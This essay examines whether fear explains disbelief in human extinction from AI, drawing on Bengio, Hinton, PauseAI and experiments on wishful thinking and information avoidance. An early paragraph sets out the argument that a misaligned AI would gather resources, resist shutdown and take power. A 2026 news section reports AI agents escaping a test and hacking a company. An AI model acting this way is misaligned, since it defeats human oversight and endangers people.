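# Existential dread and motivated disbelief in human extinction from AI

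## The claim that fear explains disbelief in extinction by AI

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe think that many others do not expect it because the prospect is too frightening or demoralizing to accept. This fear explanation relies on psychological processes that researchers have studied for decades, mostly in relation to other threats, such as nuclear war and climate change. Critics of the warnings offer the opposite explanation, that people believe in extinction by AI because of anxiety, fascination with endings or a need for meaning.

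AI companies aim to build systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task. People who warn of extinction argue that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended. They reason that almost any other goal would lead it to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both would help it achieve that goal. If it were far more capable than people, it could then take power from them or kill them without any malice.

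Nobody can calculate how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an interviewer in June 2025 that he often gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent, but added that it was "just gut" (transcript in The Singju Post, *Godfather of AI*, 2025). His friend Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, thinks people will always stay in control.

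Psychologists often reserve "fear" for the response to a definite threat and "anxiety" for a more diffuse unease about something that may or may not happen. "Dread" fits extinction better than either, because it is fear of a future event that feels catastrophic, fatal and beyond one's control. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. According to the fear explanation, dread makes people want the prospect of extinction to be false, and motivated reasoning then leads them to conclude that it is.

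### Who makes the claim

The best-known person associated with this claim is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Russell on how technical audiences react when they first hear about the risk. He says every reply starts with "but". Some listeners deny that the problem can be real. Others deflect, accepting the problem but arguing that it can't be solved, is less urgent than something else, or is best left unmentioned. Others offer an instant fix. Russell calls some of the denials wishful thinking and others "more substantial", but he does not name fear as the cause of either. People who cite him for the fear explanation are inferring a good deal from the word "denial".

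Yampolskiy, who thinks the skeptics are badly wrong, attributes their skepticism to lack of expertise in safety, ignorance of the literature, a professional habit of doubting, and above all money and careers that depend on AI going ahead. He does not list fear of extinction. The closest he comes is a remark he takes from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, that a machine able to outperform people threatens their sense of self-worth and so gives them a reason to reject claims about it. That is a motive for disbelief, but a threat to self-worth is different from dread of extinction.

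PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* is the fullest statement of this claim from campaigners. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, reports that most people first respond to the subject with ridicule, denial and disbelief. It argues that people protect themselves from bad news by refusing to accept it or by shutting it away from the rest of life (compartmentalization), and that they are especially prone to this when the news is about their own death. In its account, they still have to explain why scientists are sounding the alarm, so they decide that the companies are hyping their products or that the worriers are a cult. PauseAI holds that these stories appeal mainly because they are comforting.

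PauseAI also says that superintelligence triggers none of the inborn fears that heights or large toothed animals do, and that the fear "often only sets in after a long time of thinking about it". Fear that sets in so late cannot explain why someone laughs within a minute of hearing the idea, a difficulty PauseAI does not resolve. It might answer that a vaguer discomfort comes first, since it does describe the strain of fitting a new idea to old beliefs. But several of its other reasons for disbelief require no discomfort. A calm person could doubt the risk because the many past predictions of the end of the world were all wrong, or because new technology has mostly turned out well.

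The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody makes this claim without qualification on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. After arguing that AI will inevitably destroy humanity and getting a muted response, the author concludes that readers accept the logic but reject "the emotional consequences of the logic". The author counts jokes, silence and a flat "Yeah, I read it" as signs of this, and expects future questions about credentials to be a defence mechanism too. But a reader who found the essay weak and was too polite to say so would respond in the same ways. Because the explanation treats every possible response as a symptom, no response could disprove it, and it doesn't help distinguish frightened readers from unpersuaded ones.

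### Bengio and Hinton on their own reluctance

Two of the most eminent people in the field have described their own thinking, which is better evidence than a diagnosis of one's opponents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, began warning of catastrophe in 2023. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he took a winter and much of a spring to adjust, and he called the realization "very challenging psychologically". In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had read Russell's 2019 book on the dangers before it came out and followed the argument intellectually, without digesting what it meant for him. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

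Yoshua Bengio's account of changing his mind is the best single piece of evidence for something like the fear explanation, but it supports a modified version. Bengio dwells on the pain of learning that one's life's work may be destructive, and most of the public has no such stake. In an interview quoted by PauseAI, he said that accepting this was hard on the ego and that he "didn't want to think too much about it". He also had ordinary reasons for his earlier view: human-level AI looked decades or centuries off, and the systems in his laboratory were weak. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and then its successor GPT-4, after which he put human-level AI at 5 to 20 years away with 90 percent confidence. The prospect had become more frightening by then, but he came to believe it anyway. Bengio does not exempt himself from bias, and he asks people on both sides to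 examine the emotions behind their certainty.

Hinton describes even less disbelief. In the 2025 interview he said that he could see the threat intellectually but had not "come to terms with it emotionally", and that he did not like to think about what might happen to his children and younger relatives, because "it could be awful". Yet he believes the danger is real and spends his retirement warning people about it. Asked why he had been slow to see it, he said that the networks of twenty or thirty years ago were so primitive that it seemed silly to worry about them outsmarting anyone. He may be wrong about his own mind, but by his account his earlier disbelief had nothing to do with fear, and he avoided thinking about the danger after he had accepted it.

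### September 2026

The debate was largely confined to people who followed AI closely until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post had over 110 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

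By 2026, the word "deniers" had reached a headline in the general press. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) tied the warnings to the recent summer in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, with some 1,200 of them working together.

Psychological explanations of other people's views followed within days. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, attributed disbelief to fear, writing that some situations are so threatening that "we simply act as if they aren't there". Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim preposterous and set out to explain why people get drawn into it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed the prospect of extinction within five years without offering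 a psychological explanation. He also defended Coxon against personal attacks and granted that some of what Coxon said was true.

There is one rough count of how often each explanation turns up in argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show on science and technology, and had several language models break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and premises. On existential risk they obtained 209 conclusions, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models then grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story:

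| Argument | Side | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 12 |
| No credible near-term path to superintelligence exists | Optimistic | 10 |
| Complacency and denial delay safety work | Pessimistic | 6 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear AI | Optimistic | 2 |
| Talk of extinction reflects the status anxiety of prominent men | Optimistic | 1 |
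| Belief in doom resembles a religion | Optimistic | 1 |

Both explanations are in use, and the fear explanation was more common on this show. Its count of six is probably an upper limit, because the entry on complacency and denial combines the idea that people do not grasp the danger viscerally with the idea that researchers and institutions deny it because it is unsettling. The first describes too little fear and the second too much, which is the same difficulty as with PauseAI.

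Koçak and colleagues also identified where opposing speakers disagreed. About 40 percent of the basic disagreements over existential risk were about what causes what, and another 26 percent were about forecasts. Skeptics thus give reasons for their view, and anyone who attributes their disbelief to fear has to show that fear made those reasons look better than they are. The study cannot settle whether it did, because it did not examine why speakers said what they said.

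### What has to be true

For fear to explain a person's disbelief, four things must hold in turn:

1. The prospect of extinction by AI frightens the person.
2. The fear creates a motive to hold one belief about it over another.
3. The motive changes what the person believes.
4. The change is toward disbelief.

Ruth, a hypothetical geography teacher, hears on the radio that a scientist at an AI company puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. That evening she tells a friend that she doesn't believe it. Fear may explain her disbelief, but only if the claim frightened her and that fear led her to reject it.

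Someone who hears a news item about extinction by AI may dismiss it because it sounds like a film, without ever having been frightened. *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) starts from this possibility. Wiggins imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within fifty years. He supposes that most people would hold off on using it, and asks why AI provokes nothing like the same reaction. He answers that people respond to risks that are vivid and emotive. If he is right, the public is calm because the danger stirs little emotion, and we don't need hidden fear to explain that calm.

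Fear of human extinction from AI can also make a person want to find out whether it will happen. Similarly, someone who discovers a lump may want a scan more than reassurance. Wanting to know the truth, whatever it is, doesn't make a person prefer one answer over another.

A person may badly want a scientist who warns of extinction by AI to be wrong, look for the flaw in his case, fail to find it, and still think he may be right. Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", but he stayed worried.

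Finally, fear may strengthen her belief. She dreads being caught unprepared, lies awake reading about rogue agents, and by the end of the month thinks the scientist's figure is too low. Hinton reports a milder swing in himself. He thinks people are "toast" when he feels slightly depressed and that they will find a way when he is cheerful. Low spirits are not the same as fear, but his estimate gets more pessimistic as his mood worsens, whereas the fear explanation requires fear to make people less pessimistic.

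Fear could therefore lead people to deny the risk, make them believe in it more, or have no regular effect, with some people moving one way, some the other and many not at all. Even if Ruth is frightened, hopes the scientist is wrong and ends up sure that he is, fear may not have caused her disbelief. Fear was the cause only if she would have believed him had the prospect not frightened her. Nobody can find that out for one person after the fact, so experiments that vary fear and compare groups are especially important here.

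### Four things that pass for disbelief

It is also unclear whether Ruth disbelieves in extinction by AI or just avoids thinking about it. If asked for a number, she might say one in a million, which is disbelief in the plain sense. But she might have no number because she changes the station whenever the subject comes up. A person who never thinks about a danger has not judged it unlikely, and may avoid the subject because she suspects the danger is likely.

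She might also say "10 percent, I suppose" and believe it without feeling it, which is close to what Hinton describes. Or she might believe it, feel it, and go to work as usual. Yampolskiy calls it "implicit" denial when people accept the science but fail to come to terms with it or act on it. Oliver's evidence is of this kind too, since he looks around London and sees people reading books. But he takes the warnings seriously himself, on the word of the experts, and some of those readers may as well.

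People may fail to act on the danger because they see little they can do, rather than out of fear or doubt. Asked what an ordinary person should do, Hinton said there was not much they could do except press their governments to make the big companies work on safety.

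## How dread can lower a probability estimate: wishful thinking

Lowering their estimate of a danger can make a frightened person feel better, even though the danger stays the same. Economists explain this with anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels now from what they expect later. Someone waiting for a biopsy result suffers today over an illness she may not have, and someone with a holiday coming enjoys it for weeks before leaving. These feelings depend only on what the person expects, so a more optimistic belief brings relief immediately, whether or not it is true.

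False beliefs that bring relief also lead to worse decisions, because people act on them. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) model people whose beliefs strike the best balance between the relief and the harm. In their model, a little optimism usually does more good than harm, because the relief grows steadily with the distortion, while a small departure from the best decision does very little harm. Beliefs should therefore stray furthest from the evidence when mistakes do little harm and the comfort is large. People in the model can treat a possible event as impossible, but they can't believe in an impossible one, so nobody without a ticket expects to win the lottery. Brunnermeier and Parker think of the process as unconscious, so people can't tell by introspection that their beliefs are biased.

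They also describe an older model by George Akerlof and William Dickens, in which workers take jobs in a dangerous industry, come to play down the hazard, and may then not use safety equipment. These workers are in a position more like that of a researcher at an AI company than that of Ruth, the geography teacher who heard about extinction on the radio.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. A directional goal influences belief by affecting which memories and rules of thumb come to mind. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university remembers her good exam results more readily than her bad ones, and she feels objective because every result she remembers is real. But Kunda concluded that people believe what they want only as far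 as they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so strong arguments often lead them to accept unwelcome conclusions. Wishful thinking is therefore easiest when the evidence supports more than one reading.

### A model of the trade-off

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, turned these ideas into a model they could test with electric shocks. Suppose Ruth volunteers. A striped pattern that leans left or right flashes on a screen for 150 milliseconds. If it leans right, she has a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. If it leans left, she is safe. She has to say which way it leaned and how sure she is. She can win a prize for judging well, but her answer has no effect on the shock.

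In the model, Ruth first forms an honest belief about what she saw and then shifts to a more comfortable one. Six quantities matter:

- *p* is her honest probability that she saw the shock pattern.
- *q* is the chance of a shock if she did see it, here one third.
- *Z* is how unpleasant the shock would be.
- *σ* is how much she suffers from anticipation. It is zero for someone who never worries ahead.
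- *M* is the size of the prize for accuracy.
- *λ* is how hard she finds it to deceive herself. It rises as the pattern gets clearer.

If she lowers her belief by an amount *d*, her anxiety falls by *σqZ* × *d*. But the prize scheme pays best for an honest answer, so her expected winnings fall by (*M*/2) × *d*². Deceiving herself also takes mental effort, which enters the model as a loss of *λ* × *d*². Engelmann and colleagues took this effort term from earlier work, including a 2002 model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole.

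Ruth does best by lowering her belief until one more small step would cost as much as it relieved. At that point *σqZ* = (*M* + 2*λ*) × *d*, and solving for *d* gives

chosen belief = *p* − *σqZ*/(*M* + 2*λ*)

The experimenters can't observe her honest belief, so they compare Ruth with herself in rounds where the left-leaning pattern is the dangerous one. The same motive then makes her more confident that she saw a right-leaning pattern, by the same amount. Wishful thinking, *W*, is the gap between the two beliefs, and *p* drops out of it:

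*W* = 2*σqZ*/(*M* + 2*λ*)

For example, if *σqZ* is 1, *M* is 2 and *λ* is 4, in arbitrary units, the shift is 1/10, so an honest belief of 0.60 that she saw the shock pattern falls to 0.50. If the other pattern had been the dangerous one, her belief would have risen to 0.70, so *W* is 0.20. The shift of 0.10 brings 0.10 units of relief and a penalty of 0.05. A shift of 0.20 would bring 0.20 units of relief and an equal penalty. If the pattern is clearer, so that *λ* rises to 9, and for simplicity her honest belief stays at 0.60, the shift halves to 0.05 and she ends up at 0.55.

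The formula also predicts that clearer evidence or a larger prize will reduce wishful thinking, and that a worse outcome will increase it. If the shock were twice as unpleasant, Ruth's belief would fall to 0.40, and if it were six times as unpleasant, her belief would fall to zero.

### Five experiments with shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 1,714 people. The first was in an Amsterdam laboratory, where the experimenters adjusted the shock until each participant rated it 7 to 9 on a ten-point pain scale. The others were online and used money instead of shocks. In experiments 2 to 4, participants who saw the threatening pattern had a one-in-three chance of losing part of the money they had received at the start. The last column of the table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate people were on harmless patterns than on threatening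 ones.

| Experiment | People | Task | At stake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one flashed pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one flashed pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns in a row | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one flashed pattern | Loss of £0.50 | about 14 |
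| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one flashed pattern | Gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people identified 78.1 percent of the harmless patterns correctly and 69.8 percent of the threatening ones. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the threat reduced their advantage over chance by almost a third. Every participant saw each pattern both as the threatening one and as the harmless one, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the gap.

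People's accuracy in threat-free rounds fell between their accuracy on harmless and on threatening patterns, so the threat helped them when the comfortable answer was right. If fright had simply made them careless, they would have done best when nothing was at stake. The gap also does not come from people who imagined that their answers controlled the losses. In experiments 2 to 4, it was 8.3 points among the 81 percent who understood that their answers did not control the losses and 9.7 points among the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce.

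Ambiguity had the predicted effect in all four experiments. With electric shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium tilts and about 8 points for the hardest.

Engelmann and colleagues raised the prizes as much as 200-fold, but contrary to prediction, wishful thinking did not fall in the first three experiments. Participants did notice the larger prizes, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder. In experiment 2, wishful thinking cost them an expected 87 pence at the higher prize, about ten minutes' pay on the website that recruited them. Larger prizes helped only in the fourth experiment, when they led people to get better evidence. The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so anyone who cared enough could count them, and a larger prize reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted. It made no difference to those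 who never counted, and the few who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and had little bias left to reduce.

The size of the loss didn't matter much either. Raising it from £0.10 to £5 increased average reported anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a revised model in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit, set by how clear the evidence is, but not beyond it. In this model, more fear doesn't increase a frightened person's self-deception, because she already deceives herself as much as the evidence allows.

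The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time the bad pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time the good pattern appeared, so both could expect to finish with £8. The first group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The second showed a reverse effect of about 5 points, with greater accuracy when the pattern brought no gain. Engelmann and colleagues take this as a sign that anxiety drives wishful thinking, since the loss group reported more anxiety and less excitement. But they also found signs of hedging in the gain group. Participants who answered that they had missed a gain would at least collect the accuracy bonus if they were right, and the reverse effect was smaller among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from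 betting habits.

The link between anxiety and wishful thinking in individuals is weaker. More anxious participants showed somewhat more wishful thinking, but the correlation was statistically significant only when the analysis excluded people who had found the instructions difficult. Wishful thinking was a fairly stable trait, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a person's scores in the two halves of the rounds. Most people leaned toward the comfortable answer, but some consistently leaned away from it.

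### A weaker record elsewhere

Wishful thinking is harder to demonstrate outside these experiments than its reputation suggests. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters and 73 percent of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but people may also come to like a candidate because he seems likely to win, or the same news may shape both their preference and their forecast. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviewed only studies in which the experimenters varied what people wanted and the participants had no control over the outcome. Only 17 reports qualified.

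Most of these studies used games of chance. In the oldest, from 1951, children drew from packs in which a tenth of the cards were pictures. Almost half expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one. The tendency was weaker in adults. Across the adult studies, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't. But when experimenters asked how likely the outcome was, the effect disappeared, with an average difference of 0.01 on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. In more realistic settings, such as darts matches and estimating contests, the average difference was 0.20, based on five experiments whose results varied widely.

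When Ruth tells her friend that she doesn't believe in extinction by AI, she is making something like a flat prediction, and wishes do seem to sway predictions. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is a probability, however, and the older evidence that wishes sway probability estimates is slight.

*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* suggests that people in the card games judged the chances realistically but guessed what they would like when they had to make a guess that felt arbitrary. This could also explain part of what Engelmann and colleagues found, because their participants chose between two answers and showed the most bias when they could hardly see the pattern. The shock experiment is evidence against this explanation, because participants also stated their confidence under a scheme that paid them for honesty, and their beliefs shifted about as much as their answers did. But that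 experiment had only 60 participants, and the next three, including the one with the gap of 16.5 points, did not measure confidence.

Engelmann and colleagues attribute the poor record of earlier laboratory work to its focus on gains. That can only be part of the reason, because people could also lose points in the classic card game, and recent versions of it still found no effect on stated probabilities, although losing a point is much less frightening than waiting for a shock.

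Researchers also disagree about how people respond to bad news. In 2011 and 2012 Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that people who learn about the risks they face give unwelcome information less weight than welcome information. If so, people would systematically underreact to warnings. Punit Shah and colleagues replied in 2016 that ordinary rational updating could produce the same pattern. For example, a non-smoker who learns that lung cancer is more common than she thought should raise her estimate of her own risk by less than a smoker should. Shah and others reported in 2022 that the asymmetry appears even for events that are neither good nor bad, which give people no reason for wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues, who summarize the exchange, add that the original studies did not experimentally vary what people had reason to want. The asymmetry is therefore poor evidence for the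 fear explanation.

### Expecting the worst

Some people prepare for a bad outcome by assuming that it will happen, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. A student tells herself that she has failed an exam so that failing will hurt less and passing will be a pleasant surprise. The motive is emotional, as with wishful thinking, but it raises the estimate of the bad outcome. Krizan and Windschitl mention that people may similarly avoid overstating the chance of an outcome they hope for, because they fear being wrong or badly disappointed.

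Engelmann and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I often start out expecting the worst". Those who agreed more showed slightly less wishful thinking, though the relationship was clear only after the researchers excluded people who had struggled with the instructions. The average participant still showed wishful thinking, so that motive was stronger than the motive to expect the worst, at least for small shocks and losses.

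Extinction is an odd thing to brace for. The student benefits from her pessimism when the results arrive, but Ruth would not be alive after extinction to be glad that she had expected it. She might still brace for the years before, when she expects the news to get steadily worse, or for the humiliation of having been naive. Someone who dreads disappointment more than danger could make a higher estimate than the evidence supports.

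### From flashed patterns to extinction by AI

The evidence about extinction from AI is ambiguous enough that Ruth could make a respectable case for either side in an afternoon. Kunda would expect wishes to have the most influence under these conditions, and Engelmann and colleagues found that they did. Learning more might not reduce that influence. Massey et al. (2011) suggested that experience lets people make finer predictions but also gives them more material to justify the prediction they prefer. AI researchers have more of this material than anyone else.

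Ruth would also lose little by being wrong. If the scientist on the radio is right, she may die, but her belief won't affect whether she does, just as the participants' answers didn't affect whether they got the shock. Brunnermeier and Parker's model would therefore predict a large bias here. The experimental support is weaker, because higher stakes reduced wishful thinking only when they got people to look harder. Low stakes may likewise matter because a person whose opinion changes nothing has little reason to read technical reports, so the evidence stays as unclear to her as a pattern shown for a fraction of a second.

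Krizan and Windschitl argue that people engage in less wishful thinking when they know that events will show whether they were right. But if Ruth wrongly predicts that humanity will survive, nobody will be left to correct her, whereas a scientist who wrongly predicts extinction within ten years can expect to be questioned about it afterwards. The prospect of embarrassment, rather than dread, therefore favours reassuring forecasts over alarming ones.

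If the fear explanation is right, people should deny worse outcomes more. The original model also implies this. An outcome only six times as bad as the shock lowered Ruth's estimate from 0.60 to zero, so anyone who dreads extinction should give it no chance. But Hinton and Bengio do give it a chance. And in the experiment that varied the size of the loss, a fifty-fold increase made people more anxious but not detectably more wishful. The test was narrow, since £5 is trivial compared with everyone's death. The result also leaned in the predicted direction, and the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people deny extinction more because it is so horrible.

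In the model, the person also starts with some honest belief in the threat. Participants had felt the shock on their own wrists and knew that another might come within seconds. If Ruth's first reading of the evidence puts extinction at one in a million, she has almost no anxiety to relieve. Even if she starts at 10 percent, her anxiety about a danger spread over ten years may fade after an evening. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether wishful thinking depends on the length of the wait, and whether it would shrink if people could do something about the threat, as Ruth could, in a small way, by writing to her representative.

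Judging the tilt of stripes is also very different from weighing an argument about machines that don't exist yet. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that researchers still don't know whether biases in simple learning tasks and biases in complex reasoning about social questions share a mechanism. Hutmacher and his colleagues lean toward the view that motivated reasoning depends mainly on how central a belief is to someone's identity. If they are right, a researcher who has spent thirty years building AI has a stronger motive for disbelief than Ruth does, and that motive is closer to Bengio's hurt pride than to fear of death.

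Engelmann and colleagues could measure wishful thinking because they knew which way every pattern tilted. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI, so even if Ruth's estimate is too low, nobody can tell by how much.

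## Keeping a threat out of mind: information avoidance and the nuclear case

Ruth can also escape dread without lowering her estimate of the risk. When AI comes up on the radio again, she can change the station, listen and then turn to her marking, or follow every word and feel nothing. If most apparent disbelief is like this, fear may explain why people say so little about AI, but not what they believe about it.

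*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts avoidance as active only if the person knows the information exists and would pass it up even if it were free. Ruth is actively avoiding the technical literature on AI if someone hands her a one-page summary and she would rather not look. Her not reading it doesn't count as active avoidance if she has never heard of it or has no time to read it.

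### Why people would rather not know

Most of the reasons Golman and colleagues give for avoiding information are emotional. The simplest is anxiety, since a diagnosis can start months of worry that ignorance would have postponed. People also pay more attention to what they have just learned, so finding out something bad tends to feel worse, at least for a while, than suspecting it. And because most people feel a disappointment more strongly than a pleasant surprise of the same size, learning a result that could be good or bad seems like a poor gamble.

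Other reasons depend on what a person already thinks or has done. An optimist may avoid evidence because it would end her optimism. People avoid learning that a different choice would have turned out better. They also avoid evidence against their own opinions, especially opinions they have invested years or money in. A researcher who has spent a career on AI has that reason to skip the literature on its dangers, but Ruth does not. People can also avoid information as a tactic, as when a nervous speaker refuses to watch a video of her last talk in case it ruins the next one.

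Some people will pay to avoid learning about a threat to their health. In one experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, 5 percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they carried the milder of two herpes viruses, and 16 percent did so for the more serious one. More people avoided the more frightening result, but most still didn't pay to avoid it. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18 percent of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Of these, 23 percent, or about 4 percent of everyone who took the test, said they had been afraid to. By their own account, most of those who stayed away had some other reason, though people may be reluctant to admit to fear.

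### A test that few people take

Huntington's disease destroys nerve cells in the brain. It usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, has no cure, and kills about 20 years after onset. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of having inherited it. Since 1993 they have been able to find out for certain with a blood test, at a laboratory cost of $200 to $300.

In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) used records of 1,001 people at risk, none of whom had taken the test when they joined the study. Researchers at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada saw them roughly every nine months for up to ten years. At each visit an investigator examined the participant for early signs of the disease and recorded how likely it looked, but did not tell the participant. Participants separately estimated their own chance of carrying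 the gene, from 0 to 100.

Only about 7 percent took the test during the study. People with few or no signs had a real risk of about 50 percent and, on average, estimated it at about 40 percent. As the signs accumulated and the real risk approached 100 percent, the average estimate rose only to just over 50 percent. Of the untested participants who the investigator was at least 99 percent confident had the disease, 11 percent still said there was no chance they had the gene.

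Uncertain participants behaved more optimistically than their estimates implied. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, and they made more changes to their finances and recreation. Uncertain participants should have fallen in between, but on almost every measure they lived like people who knew they were free of the disease.

Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which an untested person can believe that she is healthy but a tested person cannot argue with her result. Four quantities decide whether she should take the test:

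- *p* is her real chance of carrying the gene.
- *Ω* is the harm of planning for a healthy life and then falling ill.
- *δ* is the comfort she gets from looking forward to good health.
- *C* is the cost of the test.

The test gives bad news with probability *p*. When it does, she gains *Ω* because she can plan correctly, and she loses *δ* because she can no longer look forward to good health. Good news changes nothing, because the model assumes that she believed it already. As long as her risk is low enough that she would otherwise live as if healthy,

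value of the test = *p* × (*Ω* − *δ*) − *C*

Suppose a healthy and well-planned life is worth 1, *p* is 0.5, *Ω* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.4 and *C* is 0.03. The test is then worth 0.02, so she takes it. If the comfort, *δ*, rises to 0.6, the test is worth −0.08, and she would refuse it even if it were free. The formula also accounts for the finding that people were more likely to take the test as their signs got worse, because a higher *p* makes a mistaken plan more likely.

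Ruth would lose little by being wrong about AI, so her *Ω* is close to zero, and on this model almost any comfort is enough to keep her from reading. But in the model, she also believes she is perfectly safe, and most of the people at risk of Huntington's did not believe this about themselves. Those with few signs put their risk at 40 percent, which is slightly hopeful but far from denial. Good news would have been an enormous relief to them, and the formula leaves this relief out.

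Brain damage may be another cause of the extreme cases. In *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out that the disease damages brain regions that people need to notice their own deficits. Patients underrate their own impairments while rating other people's accurately, and in one study half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. Klinowski and Paulsen add that people with the most visible signs were the most likely to report no risk at all, whereas in the model that answer should never become more common as risk rises. Oster and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that even people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, barely changed their estimates. That doesn't fully answer it, because unawareness can begin before diagnosis. But brain damage cannot explain why people without the gene also avoided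 the test. Wishful thinking or dread of the answer remains a good explanation for them.

### Investors who don't look

Researchers can separate looking at bad news from believing it more cleanly when they study investors. Someone with a pension in shares usually hears on the news when the market has fallen, so she already has a fair idea of what her account will show. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) predicted that she would then be less inclined to log in, because paying attention to bad news makes it hurt more.

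Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Financial Attention*, using daily logins by American investors in 2007 and 2008, a period that included the financial crash. Logins fell by 9.5 percent after the market declined, though investors looking for bargains should have logged in more then. People who held only bonds did log in more when shares fell, perhaps because they enjoyed having stayed out of the stock market. Those who avoided their accounts after falls in 2007 also tended to do so in 2008, so the habit seems fairly stable. The effect is modest, however, and Sicherman and colleagues note that a smaller study had mixed results.

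These investors might still have been avoiding news, since a fall in the market doesn't tell people exactly how much they have lost. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility by emailing investors the recent performance of a share each of them owned. They offered to pay the investors for completing a survey about that share. People whose share had gained were 20.8 percent more likely to complete the survey than people whose share had lost. In a second experiment, doubling the payment made less difference than whether the share had risen or fallen. In a third, promising new information about the share made little difference.

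People in that experiment could avoid thinking about a loss without denying it. Ruth may likewise accept what the scientist said and turn off the radio because she has already heard it.

### Numbness and blindness

Psychologists have studied nuclear war longer than any other threat of extinction, and the idea that people shut it out is almost as old as the bomb. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors in Hiroshima in 1962 and described them in *Death in Life* (1968). Many told him that they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, though they could clearly see that people were dying around them. Lifton later called this loss of feeling psychic numbing, and he argued that people who had only lived under the threat of nuclear war suffered from it too.

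The evidence from survivors is direct, though retrospective. They were numb and they knew what had happened, so numbing did not require disbelief. The case that everybody else was numb too is much weaker, because an ordinary American in 1982 had never been through anything that would overwhelm his feelings. Lifton supported it with clinical observation and with visions of the end of the world in literature and in the minds of a few unusually sensitive people. He thought that others had grown numb to what these people could imagine. But an observer can't easily tell whether someone has stopped feeling much about nuclear war or never did.

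Günther Anders, a German philosopher, proposed a different reason in a 1956 essay. He thought people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. A person can picture and mourn one death, perhaps ten, but cannot feel the deaths of a million. Anders called the result blindness to apocalypse and blamed it partly on faith in progress, which does not allow for an end. He relied on philosophical reflection, without survey or experimental evidence. His diagnosis also contradicts the fear explanation, because he complained that his contemporaries were incapable of fear and urged them to find the courage to be afraid.

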